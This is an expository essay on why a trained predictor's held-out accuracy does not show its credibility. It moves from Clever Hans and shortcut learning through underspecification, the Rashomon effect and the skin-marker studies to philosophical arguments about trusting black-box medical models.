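# Credibility and accuracy as distinct properties of a trained predictor

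## What it means for a predictor to be accurate and to be credible

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that maps an input to an output, such as a chest X-ray to a diagnosis, using a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples. Its accuracy is the share of outputs it gets right on a stated population of cases. It is credible for a stated use if people can trust it there because it has learned what that use requires. Accurate predictors are often credible, but high accuracy alone does not show how a predictor achieved it. Psychologists met the same problem in animals well before computers were used this way, and they still cite the case of a horse called Clever Hans.

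In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to add, read and know the calendar. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched for two days and found no trick.

*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that settled the matter. The main one varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when nobody present did. For addition, two men each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men knew the sum, he got 29 of 31. Another experiment used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. He answered correctly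 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of view.

Hans took his cues from the questioner's posture. He started tapping when the questioner leaned forward a little to watch his foot, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly as the count reached the right number. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

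Nobody had deliberately taught Hans to do this. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who reported on the inquiry that December, attributed it to the bread and carrots with which von Osten rewarded right answers over four years of lessons. Because von Osten knew the answers, Hans could earn as many rewards by watching him as by doing arithmetic. Hans had an excellent score in his usual lessons and shows, and nothing in them would have lowered it.

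### How a predictor gets its score

Suppose engineers want to train a predictor for pneumonia. They collect X-rays from several hospitals, each with a label, which is a doctor's verdict on whether the patient has pneumonia. The training distribution is the population of cases behind these data, with its particular hospitals, machines and mix of patients. The engineers set aside a random part of the data and train on the rest. Training usually starts from a network full of random numbers and adjusts them gradually so that the outputs agree better with the labels. A random seed, an arbitrary number that someone picks or the computer supplies, fixes the starting values and other chance elements, such as the order of the examples. The engineers then run the finished predictor on the cases they set aside, which is called the held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification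 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the full procedure for training and checking a predictor a pipeline.

The held-out cases matter because a score on the training cases overstates the predictor's accuracy. A program that had merely memorised every training image would score 100% on them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the predictor depends on the training sample, so its error there is in general a biased estimate of its true error. The predictor is already fixed when it is run on the test sample, so measuring its error there is the ordinary problem of estimating an average.

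### What a held-out score guarantees

Two averages are in play here, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set them side by side. The empirical error is the average over the $m$ held-out cases. The expected error is the average over the whole distribution from which those cases came:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i) \qquad\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

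Here $f$ is the predictor, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the expected error is one minus the accuracy. Engineers can compute $\hat R$ and want to know $R$. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring $R$ from $\hat R$: the held-out data are independent of the predictor, each case is a separate random draw from the same distribution, and there are enough cases.

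How many is enough has a definite answer. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the standard bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 10,000 held-out cases and $\delta$ at 5%, the square root is about 1.4 percentage points. So a predictor that errs on 5% of those cases has, with 95% confidence, an expected error below about 6.4%. Shrinking the margin to one point takes about 18,400 cases under this formula. 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation*, a worked example that follows the same textbook, gives about 15,000 cases for a one-sided bound and about 10,000 using the usual large-sample approximation.

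The formula does not depend on how the predictor works internally, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design and also for a horse. For the same reason, the guarantee does not distinguish a horse that counts from one that watches faces.

Reusing the held-out set is one way to weaken the guarantee. If engineers try many predictors on the same set and keep the best, the set is no longer independent of the predictors they keep. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes an extreme case in which predictors guess at random, and those that happen to do better than chance on the held-out data are kept and combined. The combined predictor does better than chance on those data but not on new data. The book adds that this is the worst case, and that popular test sets would soon have become useless if practice were like it.

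The guarantee is also limited to an average. A predictor with 95% accuracy could be wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total.

The most important limit is the assumption that the test data and future cases come from "one and the same distribution". Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no one can test this assumption directly; it guides data collection and restricts the population to which the estimate applies. To conclude that the predictor will do as well on other data sets, that it is good at the task in general, or that a hospital should act on its output, one needs separate assumptions for each conclusion and evidence for them. A held-out score is a strong result, but it shows only how often the predictor will be right, on average, about future cases from the distribution that supplied the test.

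### Shortcuts, inductive bias and distribution shift

A problem arises when more than one rule fits the data. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, a star was in the top right or bottom left, and a moon was in one of the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A held-out test with pictures from the same source cannot distinguish these rules, because all three classify the pictures correctly. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing on pictures where position no longer indicated the kind of object.

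The rule the network learned depended on its inductive bias as well as on the data. Inductive bias is the tendency that determines how a predictor extends what it learned to new cases, and it comes in large part from the network's design. The network in the experiment was fully connected, so it had a separate weight for every pixel and could easily tie an answer to a position. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from learning the position rule.

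Position is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but is not what the task is about. People decide what the task is about. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, although most people asked to sort stars from moons would go by shape.

Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody rigged. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appeared on the scan, and because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, this let it guess the diagnosis fairly well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports an image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag,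 a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer for a photograph of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag in. Machine-learning researchers call such a program a Clever Hans predictor, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates this behaviour with reliance on a shortcut.

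Predictors of this kind fail when the cue and the right answer don't occur together, and whether this happens depends on where people use them. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that they will certainly fail in the real world, where horses have no copyright notice on them. The general name for the risk is distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in use and those in the training distribution. Hans's questioners usually stood within half a metre of him. When Pfungst had them step back, Hans's answers stayed accurate up to three and a half metres, but beyond four and a half he gave no correct answers.

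### Credibility, and three claims the word can make

D'Amour and colleagues gave "credible" its present use in machine learning. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, a predictor is credible if people can trust it in practice, which often depends on the structure it encodes as well as its score. For a predictor of pneumonia, that structure would be the signs of disease in the lung. Their case for treating credibility separately starts from pipelines they call underspecified, which can return many predictors with nearly equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider public, describes the problem as a gap between the requirements engineers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The pipeline enforces accurate prediction on held-out data, but the other requirements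 may exist only in the engineers' minds.

A contract is such a requirement written down as an explicit statement of how the predictor should behave, so that a test can show that the predictor breaks it. One example is "The diagnosis does not change when someone crops the token out of the picture." A stress test evaluates the predictor on inputs chosen to check a contract that the held-out test does not check. The Ferrari with the pasted tag is a very small stress test.

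Even with a contract in hand, "this predictor is credible" can mean several things, and Hans is useful for prising them apart.

It can be a claim about behaviour, that the predictor does what its users require under the conditions in which they use it. This claim does not depend on how the predictor produces its answers. Hans meets the requirement if he is used for a courtyard show where the questioner always knows the answer, but not if he is used to do sums that nobody has done yet.

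Calling a predictor credible can mean that its outputs depend on the things the task is about. Hans fails this standard even on a day when all his answers in the courtyard are right. Checking whether a predictor meets it requires either an experiment that removes a cue, as the blinders did, or a faithful explanation, meaning a correct account of what an output depended on.

Calling a predictor credible can also be a claim about the evidence available to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. Its behaviour and reasons, by contrast, are facts about the predictor, whatever anyone believes. *Trust in AI* (2022) defines a trustworthiness score as our subjective likelihood, given the evidence we have, that a model will keep a contract. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes the same distinction but treats trustworthiness as a property of the model, which is trustworthy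 if it is capable of keeping the contract. Trust is the user's attitude, and it is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The US Food and Drug Administration also ties credibility to evidence, and to a context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question.

People can have evidence for a false claim and lack evidence for a true one. After September 1904, a newspaper reader who believed in Hans could cite the commission's statement, which had thirteen signatures, although Stumpf later insisted that the commission had only ruled out tricks and never declared that the horse could reason. A pneumonia predictor may base its predictions on the lungs even though nobody has yet tested it outside the hospitals that supplied its data. A doctor elsewhere then has no better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the one that relies on the token.

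### The four combinations

A predictor can be accurate, credible, both, or neither. One example is predicting whether a roast chicken is cooked through. Here, a predictor is accurate if it is right about the chickens in the cook's own kitchen, while its intended use covers any chicken in any oven.

| | Credible | Not credible |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | The cook probes the thickest part of the bird with a good thermometer. | The cook goes by the clock, with the same oven and the same size of bird every Sunday. |
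| **Not accurate** | The cook probes the same spot with a cheap thermometer whose readings wander by several degrees. | The cook goes by how brown the skin is. |

Timing a roast by the clock is a shortcut. It works every Sunday, but the meat comes out raw the first time the cook roasts a larger bird at a friend's house. If the cook never leaves that kitchen or changes butcher, the timing gives the right result, though for the wrong reasons.

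People tend to forget the case of the cheap thermometer. It measures the right thing badly, so it is often wrong about whether a nearly done bird is cooked. But its errors are about the same size in every kitchen, so a cook who knows their size can wait for a few extra degrees. The basis for its verdicts is always sound. Whether it performs well enough depends on the use, and it isn't good enough for a cook who can't allow those extra degrees.

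In machine learning, a credible predictor can score lower than a less credible one. Suppose two programs diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, one using only the lungs and the other also using the hospital's metal token in the image. If pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others, the token carries real information about the diagnosis. The program that uses it can therefore be more accurate on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals, and a larger test set would confirm the difference. It loses this advantage on X-rays from a new hospital.

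## The view that credibility must be tested separately from accuracy

The pneumonia program that reads the hospital's metal token scores well because the token carries information. A pipeline can also return a predictor that relies on a shortcut even when the shortcut brings no advantage. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* addresses this second possibility, which is the clearest reason for testing credibility separately from accuracy.

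The argument for this view starts with the class of predictors from which a pipeline chooses, such as all the possible settings of the weights in a network of a given design. Training searches this class for a predictor with low error on the training distribution, $P$, and the held-out test checks that the search succeeded. A large class contains a set of many predictors, $\mathcal{F}^*$, whose error is close to the lowest attainable. The pipeline's only criterion is held-out error, on which these predictors tie, however differently they treat unfamiliar cases. Which of them the engineers get therefore depends on something else, perhaps the random seed or the order of the examples. Even if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains a credible predictor, a good score gives the engineers no reason to think that they have it.

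Although the choice is arbitrary, it isn't uniformly random over $\mathcal{F}^*$, because inductive bias makes some members more likely than others. A convolutional network, for example, would not have learned to sort stars from moons by position. An engineer who knows that the design favours the intended rule therefore has reason to expect a credible predictor. But that expectation rests on knowledge of the design, and the held-out test has not checked it. D'Amour and colleagues object to the common habit of treating predictors as equivalent because their scores match.

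### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians had noticed the problem much earlier. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, observed that a class of functions often contains many different ones with about the same minimum error rate. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened.

In Breiman's simplest example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates such a tie with three equations that together use 14 variables, none of which appears in all three. An analyst who wants to know which variables matter would therefore get a different answer from each equation. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on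 the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman was arguing with statisticians who fitted a simple equation to data and then drew conclusions about nature from it. For prediction, he was content to judge a model by its test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, extends the worry to people who only want to automate a task. A hospital may not care how its software works, but it does care whether the software still works with a new scanner. D'Amour writes that accuracy on the training distribution is typically necessary for a model to be useful, but often not sufficient. D'Amour, who led the underspecification study, admits realising only after it was finished that Breiman had already included a small version of its experiment.

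D'Amour reports that the effect grew as predictors improved, even though one might expect there to be fewer ways to copy nature's outputs very closely than to copy them roughly. The gains in image recognition and language processing came from searching ever larger classes of predictors, which contained many more ways of doing well on a test set than researchers had imagined.

Breiman suggested averaging many of the competing models, which makes the output more stable and often more accurate. D'Amour doubts that this solves the problem, because averaging contradictory models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer to a question the data leave open. In the underspecification study, the average sometimes did worse on a stress test than the best single model included in it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) adds that many different averages may also fit the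 data equally well, in which case the same ambiguity remains among the averages.

### How tightly accuracy ties two predictors together

Some simple mathematics shows what equal accuracy does and doesn't imply. Let $f$ and $g$ be two predictors, and let $A_P$ stand for accuracy on $P$. Wherever their outputs are the same, they are both right or both wrong, so any gap in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree:

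$$|A_P(f)-A_P(g)|\;\le\;\Pr_P[\,f(X)\neq g(X)\,]$$

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive the same bound for a finite set of examples. The bound also holds on any other distribution $Q$ if disagreement is measured on $Q$, and the gap there reaches the bound if one predictor is right every time the two disagree. But disagreement on $P$ does not limit disagreement on $Q$. Two predictors that disagree on one case in a thousand under $P$ will disagree on every case under $Q$ if $Q$ contains only cases where they disagree. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026), which proposes ways to measure agreement between models, notes that a shift in the inputs can change the measured agreement arbitrarily even when neither model changes.

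The bound also doesn't hold in reverse. Two predictors that are each 95% accurate can disagree on as many as 10% of cases, even within the training distribution, because they may make their mistakes on different cases.

Suppose two programs sort photographs of skin lesions into malignant and benign. One, the lesion reader, uses the lesion's appearance, and the other, the marker reader, uses whether a doctor has drawn on the surrounding skin with a surgical pen. In most photographs the two cues agree, because doctors usually mark only the lesions that look malignant. Both programs then give the same output, which is right 95% of the time. In the remaining photographs the cues conflict, as when a harmless-looking lesion has ink around it. The lesion reader is still right 95% of the time on these, but the marker reader always gives the opposite output, so it is right 5% of the time.

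| Share of photographs where the cues conflict | Lesion reader | Marker reader | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | none |
| 0.2% | 95% | 94.8% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

If the cues conflict in 0.2% of the training distribution, a held-out test of 1,000 images will contain about two images that could distinguish the programs, and roughly one such test in seven will contain none. The chance variation in the score is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly four times the true gap. Suppose a clinic buys the program that relies on the marker, and its nurses mark every lesion before photographing it. If half the lesions look harmless, the cues conflict in half the photographs and the program does no better than chance.

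A much larger test would reveal the difference, since 100,000 images would contain about 200 conflicts. This works only if conflicts occur in the training distribution at all. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general version of this limit. Of all the models that fit the observed data, two differ most in what they predict when someone edits the input. Any model a learner chooses must differ from at least one of these two by at least half the distance between them, and the data don't reveal which of the two is true. More data does not reduce this limit if the cases that would separate the two models never occur in it.

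Khanzadeh and colleagues also show this in trained networks. Each of their images contains three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the correct answer depends on whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers recoloured a single digit or swapped it for another, the networks gave the wrong answer on 26% of the edits. A rule based only on colour has the same error rate. When the researchers instead trained networks on images in which one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edits fell to 3% as the training set grew, because some of the additional images contained conflicts.

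Predictors can also agree perfectly on familiar cases and still differ on new ones. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compared five policies, which are predictors that choose an action at each step of a task. The policies behaved identically in a training environment with five jobs to complete, but their success rates diverged when there were six to ten jobs. A combined policy that permitted any action chosen by at least one of the five still contained a way to succeed every time, but the five-job environment gave no means of identifying it.

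Disagreement among similarly accurate predictors can be useful. Hsu and colleagues took a large set of decision trees with nearly equal accuracy and altered inputs to fool the most accurate one. When they ran the other trees on the altered inputs, the trees that had disagreed most with the best one on ordinary data tended to be the most accurate. Once an institution discovers a fault in one predictor, it may therefore be able to switch to another without retraining.

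Small shifts are less dangerous. Hsu and colleagues prove that a predictor whose error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best available on one distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on a second, provided that the right output for a given input stays the same and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$. In the lesion example, with a tolerance of two percentage points, the guarantee covers only a rise in the share of conflicts from 0.2% to just under 0.25%. The theorem is cautious, since the marker reader stays within two points of the lesion reader until the share reaches about 2.2%. Both figures are far below the share in the clinic that marks every lesion.

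### What a score does to the odds

The same argument has a Bayesian form, which deals with what a person should believe on seeing a score. Let $C$ mean that the predictor is credible, $\bar C$ that it is not, and $s$ its held-out score. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(C\mid s)}{\Pr(\bar C\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(C)}{\Pr(\bar C)}\times\frac{\Pr(s\mid C)}{\Pr(s\mid \bar C)}$$

The left side is the odds that the predictor is credible once the score is known. The first factor on the right is the odds before the score is known, and the second is the probability of the score from a credible predictor divided by its probability from one that isn't credible. If the score is equally likely from both, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

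Suppose an engineer has one of the two skin programs and thinks it is equally likely to be either. Conflicts make up 0.2% of the training distribution, and the program gets 950 of 1,000 held-out images right. The lesion reader would produce exactly this score about 1.03 times as often as the marker reader, so the engineer's confidence that it is the lesion reader should rise from 50% to about 51%.

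Suppose a colleague finds the two photographs in the held-out test set where the cues conflict, and the program was right on both. The lesion reader gets two such photographs right with probability $0.95^2$, and the marker reader with probability $0.05^2$. The first is 361 times the second, which raises the engineer's confidence to 99.7%. The total score already included both photographs, but it gave them no more weight than any other two images.

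This is the most favorable case for a separate test of credibility, because the engineer had only two candidates to consider and the colleague had already thought of ink as a possible shortcut. A program that passes this check could still rely on another cue that nobody has thought of.

The prior odds that a predictor is credible reflect what is known about the pipeline that produced it, including the pipeline's inductive bias and its record on similar tasks. If a pipeline nearly always yields credible predictors, that record justifies confidence in the next one, and a good score leaves this confidence unchanged.

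### Models that fit equally well and forecast differently

The lesion example makes the two rules easy to name. In the underspecification study, D'Amour and colleagues begin with something less contrived, a textbook model of an epidemic that has only two unknown numbers. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}-\frac{I}{D}\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}$$

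Here $\beta$ is the rate at which infectious people transmit the disease, and $D$ is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I$$

Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts fix this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately.

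Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling every three and a half days. A transmission rate of $\beta=0.4$ with $D=5$ infectious days and a rate of about $\beta=0.27$ with $D=15$ both produce this growth. Each infected person initially infects $\beta D=2$ others in the first case and 4 in the second. In the model, the share of the population that is infectious at one time peaks at $1-(1+\ln\beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is 15% in the first case and 40% in the second. The first weeks of data fit both cases, so someone planning hospital beds can't use them to determine which peak to expect.

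D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data repeatedly from different starting values, and the forecast depended on those values. In principle, perfect counts would separate the two cases, because $S/N$ is never exactly 1, but noise in real counts hides so small a difference. It is much easier to tell the cases apart if doctors measure how long patients stay infectious, because they then know $D$ and can get $\beta$ from the growth rate. Researchers can also look for the ambiguity deliberately. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* mentions work by Letham and colleagues (2016), who searched for a pair of models of a changing system that both fit the data well but gave maximally different predictions.

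The next example in the underspecification study is a simplified neural network that permits exact mathematical analysis. Each unit in its first layer passes a random weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. Training fits only the weights that combine these random features into an output. Two such networks that differ only in their random features have practically the same error on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the average input in a direction chosen to harm the first network, which greatly increased its error but had little effect on the second's.

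If the second network performs almost as well on the shifted inputs, those inputs can't be much harder in themselves. The first network's drop in performance depends on the features it received by chance. D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift with knowledge of those features, so the result shows that a harmful shift exists, not that one is likely in practice. Their experiments with retrained full-size networks provide evidence about how likely one is.

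The same thing happens in genetics with an ordinary linear model. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a score for disease risk can use any one of several variants as a stand-in for the one that affects the risk. Within one population, the choice makes little difference to accuracy. But which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so two scores that were equally accurate in one population can differ in accuracy in another.

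### When the shortcut carries real information

In all these examples, a credible predictor would have been just as accurate, or nearly so. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish them from a better-known failure, in which scoring well on the training distribution structurally conflicts with behaving as intended. This conflict arises when the shortcut carries information that the intended cue doesn't supply, as the metal token did. The predictor that scores best is then less credible, and a pipeline that returns it has applied its selection criterion correctly.

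Ink marks around skin lesions are their example. A doctor may mark a lesion because of something that isn't visible in the photograph, such as how fast the patient says it has grown. The ink then adds something to what the picture shows, and a program that uses both can be more accurate than the lesion reader wherever doctors mark lesions in this way. (In the worked example above, the ink added nothing once the lesion was known.)

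*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested for this in a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical pen. The ink reduced the share of benign moles that the network correctly classified from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising false alarms from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, the network correctly classified 97.2% of the benign moles, with three false alarms.

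Because the lesions were the same each time, the experiment leaves little doubt that ink changes the output. How the network came to respond to ink is less certain. The study suggests that markings were more common in the training images of melanomas, and that this "may have" produced the association. The cropped images gave better results than the photographs taken before anyone drew on the skin, so the tighter view must have helped in some way besides removing the ink.

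The network was also far from relying on ink alone. The study reports the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. This was 0.969 without ink and 0.922 when every lesion had ink. A network that relied only on ink would get 0.5 in the second case, because ink would no longer distinguish one lesion from another. This network could still use the lesions themselves to separate melanomas from benign moles fairly well, but ink raised the scores of benign moles above the fixed threshold for an alarm. A predictor can use the intended cue and a shortcut together, so credibility may be a matter of degree.

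How to fix a predictor depends on whether the problem is underspecification or structural conflict. If the pipeline is underspecified, engineers can add a requirement, such as passing a stress test with drawn-on ink, and still find a predictor with nearly the same held-out score. In a structural conflict, they have to accept a lower score on the training distribution or change the data. The ink study recommends changing the data by keeping skin markings out of images intended for the network.

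The two problems also look different when engineers train the same pipeline several times. Underspecification makes the predictors differ in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a structural conflict pushes them all towards the same shortcut. Large differences between runs are therefore a sign of underspecification, but small differences are not evidence that the predictors are credible.

Credibility and accuracy can be hard to separate in practice. In the coloured-digit task, shape determines the right answer as surely as colour does, so a credible predictor need not lose any accuracy in principle, but handwriting is harder to read than colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained three networks on images where colour was uninformative, and these scored 98.7% on images where colour and size agreed, while three networks that used colour scored 100%. Of the 18 networks they examined, those with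 the shortcut were among the best scorers.

### When a score does count as evidence

Equal accuracy can give some information about credibility, so saying that it gives none overstates the argument. The odds formula makes it fairly easy to see where that claim fails.

A poor score still counts against a model. If the intended lesion reader should classify about 950 of 1,000 images correctly, a program that gets 850 right is almost certainly not the intended one. A poor score doesn't prove that a model uses the wrong cues, because a credible predictor can have low accuracy, but it may be reason enough not to use the model. The view that credibility needs its own tests still requires accuracy too.

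A good score is strong evidence of credibility when predictors that lack credibility could not have reached it. If the marker and the lesion conflict in half of the training distribution, a predictor that reads the marker scores 50%, so a score of 95% rules it out. The held-out test then in effect includes the stress test. Collecting varied data can therefore make accuracy a test of credibility, at least for shortcuts that fail on those data. A predictor could still score well by using a third cue that agrees with the lesion in every photograph.

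Under the formula, a higher score can also lower the odds. This happens in a structural conflict, when the score is higher than the intended cue alone could achieve. On the coloured digits, a perfect score would have been a reason to suspect that a network was using colour.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that large sets of near-equal models arise in noisy problems, where the input doesn't determine the output, as when a city tries to predict which of its manholes will catch fire. Rudin adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without this noise, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair. This is a reasonable caution against assuming that every problem has a vast set of ties. But the digit task has no such noise, and networks that made no held-out errors still failed on a quarter of the edits. Reducing noise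 removes only some of the ties, because two cues that always occur together can sustain a tie without any noise.

Very high accuracy also limits how badly a predictor can do elsewhere, when the new cases are of familiar kinds. If no kind of case is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the training distribution, the error in use is at most $k$ times the error on the training distribution. With a training-distribution error of 0.1% and $k=10$, the error in use can't exceed 1%, whatever rule the predictor follows. For the skin programs, conflicts went from 0.2% of photographs to 50%, so $k$ is 250. Multiplying their error of about 5% by 250 gives more than 100%, so this sets no limit. If a hospital's new scanner produces images of a kind that never occurred in the training distribution, no value of $k$ is large enough.

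## The view that well-measured accuracy is enough

The clinic that marks every lesion could find out from laboratory results that it had bought the wrong skin program, without looking inside the program. The marker reader would classify every lesion as malignant, and the laboratory would find about half of them harmless. Twenty results would be enough, because the marker reader would be right on about 10 of them and the lesion reader on about 19.

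Some philosophers and legal scholars think that trust in a predictor should rest on its measured record of being right at the job in question, and that an explanation of how it does the job is optional. They have argued this mostly about medicine, where the demand for explanations is strongest.

### London's argument from medical practice

The philosopher Alex John London argued for this view in 2019. He first says that the demand for explanations seems sensible because in some trades an expert's explanation is very good evidence. A structural engineer knows how steel behaves and what loads a bridge will carry, and can work out beforehand whether it will stand. The engineer's explanation deserves trust because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes.

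Doctors often act without a full explanation. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure how it works. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they often rely on experience they couldn't fully explain, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A program that finds patterns without a theory is therefore less foreign to medicine than its critics suppose.

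Convincing explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The people who took the supplements got more lung cancer and died at a higher rate, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

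London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should. If two programs read the same scans and one misses fewer cancers, patients are better off with that one. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

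London's position is demanding. He would restrict each program to the tasks for which it has been validated, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the program on several data sets that reflect the range of places where doctors will use it, and would look for circumstances in which it fails. A prospective trial, which follows new patients over time, would then compare it with existing care on outcomes that matter to patients. Audits would continue after the trial.

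London uses the restriction to specific tasks to answer a well-known objection. Caruana and colleagues (2015) reported that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network had correctly performed the task its data supported, which was predicting who is likely to die under standard care. Predicting who would die without that care is a different task, and nobody had validated the network for it.

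The reply is right about the network, but an accuracy figure alone would have given a hospital no reason to ask what the network was predicting.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A randomised drug trial measures what the pill does because chance decides who takes it. A held-out score involves no such experiment. Aspirin also acts on human bodies, which are much the same from one hospital to the next, whereas a program that reads X-rays also responds to whatever the local scanner and staff add to the image. Good results at one hospital are therefore weaker evidence for the next hospital when they come from a program than when they come from a pill.

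### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

London's conclusion fits reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people know little about how their eyes work, but they are still justified in believing there is a cup on the table when they see one.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical software under the name computational reliabilism. Their formal statement, which comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations, compares two probabilities:

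$$\Pr(\text{next results trustworthy}\mid\text{reliable system})\;>\;\Pr(\text{next results trustworthy}\mid\text{unreliable system that was lucky})$$

Both systems have produced good results. The inequality is nearly true by definition, but it is hard to tell which system one has. Durán and Jongsma list four indicators. Developers can compare outputs with known solutions and experimental data, vary the model to see whether a result is an artefact of how they built it, examine the past successes and failures of similar systems and methods, and consult experts in the field. Together these give broader evidence than a score, and varying the model comes close to a stress test.

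Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency can serve the same purpose. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap over a photograph of a mole to show which parts the first program used. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to inspect as the first. Durán and Jongsma waver a little on transparency, introducing computational reliabilism as not requiring it but later calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

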